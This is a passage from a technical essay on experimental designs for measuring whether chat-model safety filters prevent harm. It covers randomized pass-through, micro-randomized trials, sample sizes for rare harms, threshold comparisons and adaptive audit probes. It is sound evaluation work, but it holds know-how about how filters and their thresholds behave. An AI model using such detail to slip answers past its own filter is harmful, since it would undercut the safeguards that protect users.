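Randomly assigning one regime to each whole conversation avoids much of this exposure. If the developer is choosing between thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85, a random 5% of conversations can use 0.85 from start to finish. The filter still blocks everything above 0.85, and each conversation in that group has a weight of 20 however long it lasts. Comparing the two groups directly estimates the effect of the planned change, including how users respond. If users often start a new conversation after a refusal, the regime should be assigned by account instead.

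Fresh and Shin connect turn-level draws to sequential multiple assignment randomized trials, which randomize participants again at later stages of treatment. This suggests a compromise for filters, in which the developer could make one draw when a message is first flagged and another only if a second message is flagged later, so that long conversations wouldn't accumulate ten draws.

### Micro-randomized trials

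Randomizing at every turn is sometimes a reasonable design. In *Micro-Randomized Trials*, Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed a design for health apps that randomly assigns each participant hundreds or thousands of times. Their example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, it has a 40% chance of sending a suggestion to be active, so each person is randomized 210 times. The outcome is the number of steps in the next hour. Researchers can compare a person's steps after a suggestion with the same person's steps at other times, so these trials need far fewer participants than a full factorial experiment, which assigns each person once to a fixed combination of components.

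Micro-randomized trials estimate the effect of one intervention, given how the system behaves at the other decision points. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, distinguish the proximal effect, on the outcome that immediately follows, from lagged effects on later outcomes. Both depend on how often the trial intervened at other times. For example, a reminder may do less for someone who has already had four that day. Boruvka and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting the intervention probabilities with the estimate. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, state that the effect doesn't compare always intervening with never intervening.

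If the outcome covers several turns, the weight can again become a long product. Lin and Qian define the effect so that only the reference action occurs during the rest of the outcome window, and they weight by the inverse probability of that action at each later turn. For a filter with a 5% pass rate, the choice of reference action strongly affects the weights. Two later turns multiply the weight by $1/0.95^2$, or 1.11, if the reference action is ordinary filtering, and by 400 if it is passing. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a single pass followed by ordinary filtering from data that are almost useless for studying a conversation with no filter.

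*MCMTC* (Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter, 2022) offers questions for choosing between designs. Micro-randomized trials suit questions about when to intervene under conditions that change within minutes, hours or days. For a chat model, one such question is whether a steering note helps more right after a distressing message or a few turns later. The outcome could be the risk of the user's next message, since users' messages arrive quickly and often. Randomizing once per conversation or account is better for testing whether to remove a filter.

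These trials also randomize only at some moments. HeartSteps shouldn't prompt someone who is driving, and a chat system might randomize only for messages that score from 0.80 to 0.85. Fresh and Shin point out that the estimated effect applies only to histories where the system randomized. Randomizing for borderline messages therefore provides no evidence about messages that score 0.95.

Researchers have begun to use the design with AI systems. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) reports a trial in a psychotherapy class whose students practiced on simulated conversations. After every session, the system chose one of four follow-up activities with equal probability. Students reflected on either the whole session or individual utterances, with or without AI feedback. Few students completed the whole-session reflections, so the researchers concentrated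 on reflections about individual utterances. A filter is easier to randomize than a learning activity because it doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation.

### How many conversations a rare harm requires

Severe harms are rare, and rarity drives up the size of any experiment. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 ends in a severe harm with the filter on, and the developer wants to know whether turning it off would double that rate. Let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the harm rates with and without the filter, and $k$ the share of conversations without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about

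$$N=\frac{7.85}{(r_0-r_1)^2}\left[\frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{k}+\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{1-k}\right]$$

conversations. The 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Design | Conversations needed | With filter off | Extra harmful endings | Conversations to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off for half | 471,000 | 235,000 | 24 | 471,000 |
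| Filter off for 5% | 3.2 million | 161,000 | 16 | 3.2 million |
| Filter off for 5% of flagged conversations | 2.4 million | 1,180 | 12 | 23,600 |

The 5% design needs seven times as many conversations as the even split, but it causes a third less harm. The smaller share is usually better for a service with hundreds of millions of users, because it can easily supply the extra conversations and reducing harm matters more. A fresh 5% draw at each of three turns would need about 1.26 billion conversations to make the same comparison.

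In the last row, the filter would fire in only 1% of conversations, and the system makes the draw the first time it would fire. Among these conversations, 0.5% end in harm with the filter and 1.5% without it. The two groups are treated identically until the draw, so the analyst can ignore conversations that never reach it. This only modestly reduces the traffic needed, but reviewers grade 23,600 conversations instead of 3.2 million.

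That saving matters because grading errors can greatly increase the number of conversations needed. The grader from earlier misses 20% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If one in 10,000 conversations is harmful, it produces about 200 false alarms per 10,000 conversations for at most one real case. With an even split, each group would then need 51 million conversations instead of 235,000, so for harms this rare people have to check what the grader flags.

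Smaller effects also need much larger experiments. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.2 in 10,000 would take 4.3 million conversations in each group. If the system draws once per account, repeat users further increase the number of conversations needed, by a factor of 1.9 in the earlier example of users with ten conversations each.

Someone who wants to loosen a filter may instead aim to show that harm stays below some threshold. If $n$ answers pass the filter and none leads to harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless passes, and more if even one pass leads to harm.

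For micro-randomized trials, the sample size formula must also account for repeated draws from the same people. *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) provides a sample size calculator, and Lin and Qian's formula covers yes-or-no outcomes when there are more than two intervention options.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A developer who can't randomize may already have some useful variation. A filter with a threshold of 0.80 blocks a message that scores 0.801 but not one that scores 0.799, although the two are probably much alike. A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes for messages like these, just above and just below the threshold.

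Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors did this with a Facebook classifier for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments whose score exceeded one threshold. Above a higher threshold it deleted them and warned the user. The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million adult users in the United States from June to August 2022. Other systems and user reports also affected what happened to comments, so crossing the threshold changed only the probability of deletion. The estimate divides one jump by the other:

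$$\text{effect at threshold }t=\frac{\text{jump in the average outcome at }t}{\text{jump in the probability of deletion at }t}$$

The analysis used the first comment by each user, or in each thread, that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, and gave more weight to the closest scores. A wider range would provide more data but make the comments on the two sides of the threshold less alike.

| Effect of a deletion | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Average just below the threshold |
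|---|---|---|
| Later hidden or deleted comments, short threads | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 1.5 |
| Later comments, short threads | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | 27.7 |
| User's hidden or deleted comments, next 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 0.23 |
| User's posts and comments, next 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | 13 |

Short threads had no more than 20 comments before the one in question, and the last two rows are for users with no recent violations. Deletion roughly halved these users' rule-breaking over the next week, and the reduction was still there after 28 days, when the drop in their posting was no longer distinguishable from zero. In short threads, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people. It had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding comments had no clear effect either.

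Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that Facebook still hid comments just below the deletion threshold, so these effects compare deleting a comment with hiding it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of deletion from the effect of the warning that came with it. The outcome counts only rule-breaking that Facebook caught.

A filter's developer could run the same analysis on logged conversations, using the first message in each that scored near the threshold. This would estimate the effect of blocking one borderline answer, with the filter working as usual afterward. The estimate would be biased if users had learned to stay just below the threshold, and an unusually large number of scores there would be a warning sign.

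Delays are another source of variation. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. They rejected randomized removal for practical and ethical reasons. Volunteer moderators often took hours to remove a comment, and some commenters kept posting in the meantime. The researchers used these commenters' behavior to separate the effect of the removal from that of having written a bad comment. They found that removal reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but found no evidence that it caused other improvements, such as less toxic language. This approach could work for account restrictions that wait for a human reviewer, but not for an automatic filter, which acts too fast.

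### Filters with more than one input

Many filters don't have a single threshold. A filter might fire only when the latest message's score and a score for the whole conversation both exceed 0.8, and with more inputs the boundary quickly becomes hard to describe. Narita and Yata avoid having to describe it. For each case, they define an approximate propensity score, which is the average probability of intervention among inputs very close to that case's own:

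$$p^{A}(x)=\lim_{\delta\to0}\frac{\int_{B(x,\delta)}A(x^*)\,dx^*}{\int_{B(x,\delta)}dx^*}$$

Here $A(x^*)$ is the probability that the algorithm intervenes on inputs $x^*$, and $B(x,\delta)$ is a ball of radius $\delta$ around $x$. The data can identify an effect at $x$ only if this score lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the two-score example, it is 0 or 1 almost everywhere, but it is one-half along the edges of the region where the filter fires and one-quarter at the corner where both scores equal 0.8.

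To compute it, the analyst rescales the inputs to have the same spread, draws many random points close to each case, runs the algorithm on all of them and records the fraction on which it intervenes. The analyst then keeps the cases where this fraction is strictly between 0 and 1 and estimates the effect while adjusting for the fraction. Narita and Yata suggest repeating this with several values of $\delta$ to check whether the estimate is stable. The method only requires running the filter, which its developer can do. But it assumes that nearby inputs represent similar cases. That is reasonable for scores, but raw text has no obvious equivalent of a small random step.

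If the filter includes some random pass-through, the same procedure uses both the random passes and the boundary cases. Without pass-through, it can estimate effects only at the boundary. A threshold comparison at 0.80 measures the harm from the first few answers that a looser filter would pass. If harm rises steeply with the score, we can infer little from this about answers at 0.85 and almost nothing about those at 0.95.

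### Sending trials where the logs are thin

Uniform pass-through also uses trials on cases the log already covers. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to avoid this. Its algorithms learn what they can from the logs and try out in the real system only the actions the logs don't support well. However, the paper aims to find the best policy rather than measure how well a given one would do.

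Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, address the measurement problem. Their method, CAD, adds a limited number of trials, called probes, to a fixed log. Let $d^{g}(s,a)$ be how often the regime of interest would be in state $s$ and take action $a$, and let $q(s,a)$ be how often that pair occurs in the log and probes combined. CAD chooses the probes to minimize

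$$\Psi(q)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{g}(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

This equals 1 when the combined data match the regime exactly, and grows without limit as the frequency of any pair the regime requires approaches zero. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the mean squared error of the final estimate, which uses marginalized importance weights, is at most proportional to $\Psi(q)/n$.

Probes can only reach situations that the system's own dynamics produce. In the two-turn example, a developer can't make users send high-risk second messages, but can make such messages more common by passing the first answer. Suppose the regime of interest is no filter and, without probes, high-risk messages pass with probability 0.001. The criterion for the second turn is then about 800. If 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations are probes that pass both answers, it falls to about 56. If the probes filter the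 first answer and pass the second, it falls only to about 105, because half as many probes reach a high-risk second message.

The analyst doesn't know in advance how users will respond, so CAD works in rounds, usually three. In each round, the analyst uses all the data so far to estimate which situations the regime would lead to, chooses the best probes, runs them and adds the results to the data.

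Li and colleagues tested CAD on three tasks. The first was a 15-square grid in which the logged policy rarely visited the squares that the target policy used. The second was a simulated lunar landing. The third used real traffic recorded by Waymo, the driverless car company, with the probes run in a simulator. The table shows one setting from each task, and the errors are on a different scale in each row.

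| Task | Logged runs | Probes | Log only | Random probes | Running the target policy | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (mean squared error) | 100 | 5 | 8.81 | 8.49 | 0.74 | 0.085 |
| Lunar landing (mean squared error) | 1,000 | 100 | 120.7 | 154.0 | 48.6 | 30.7 |
| Driving (root mean squared error × 100) | 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |

Random probes helped little in these settings, and on the lunar landing they did worse than using the log alone. On the grid, CAD's large advantage over running the target policy had almost disappeared by 200 probes, when CAD's error was 0.004 and the target policy's was 0.006. In one driving setting, with 500 logged runs and 100 probes, running the target policy did slightly better than CAD (1.55 against 1.72), but the difference was within the margin of error.

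None of the tests involved a language model. The driving study described each moment with 12 numbers and grouped the moments into 40 clusters. A conversation would need a similarly short summary. If that summary left out something that affects harm, CAD could send its probes to the wrong place or give them the wrong weights.

CAD's budget also limits only the number of trials, not the harm they cause. In the two-turn example, the 1,000 probes that pass both answers would let through about 600 answers to high-risk messages, leading to roughly 180 more harmful endings than if the second filter had blocked those answers. A developer would have to add a limit on expected harm or exclude the most dangerous requests from the start. Paid testers could replace users in some probes, but they may react to an answer differently from someone who wanted it for a real purpose.
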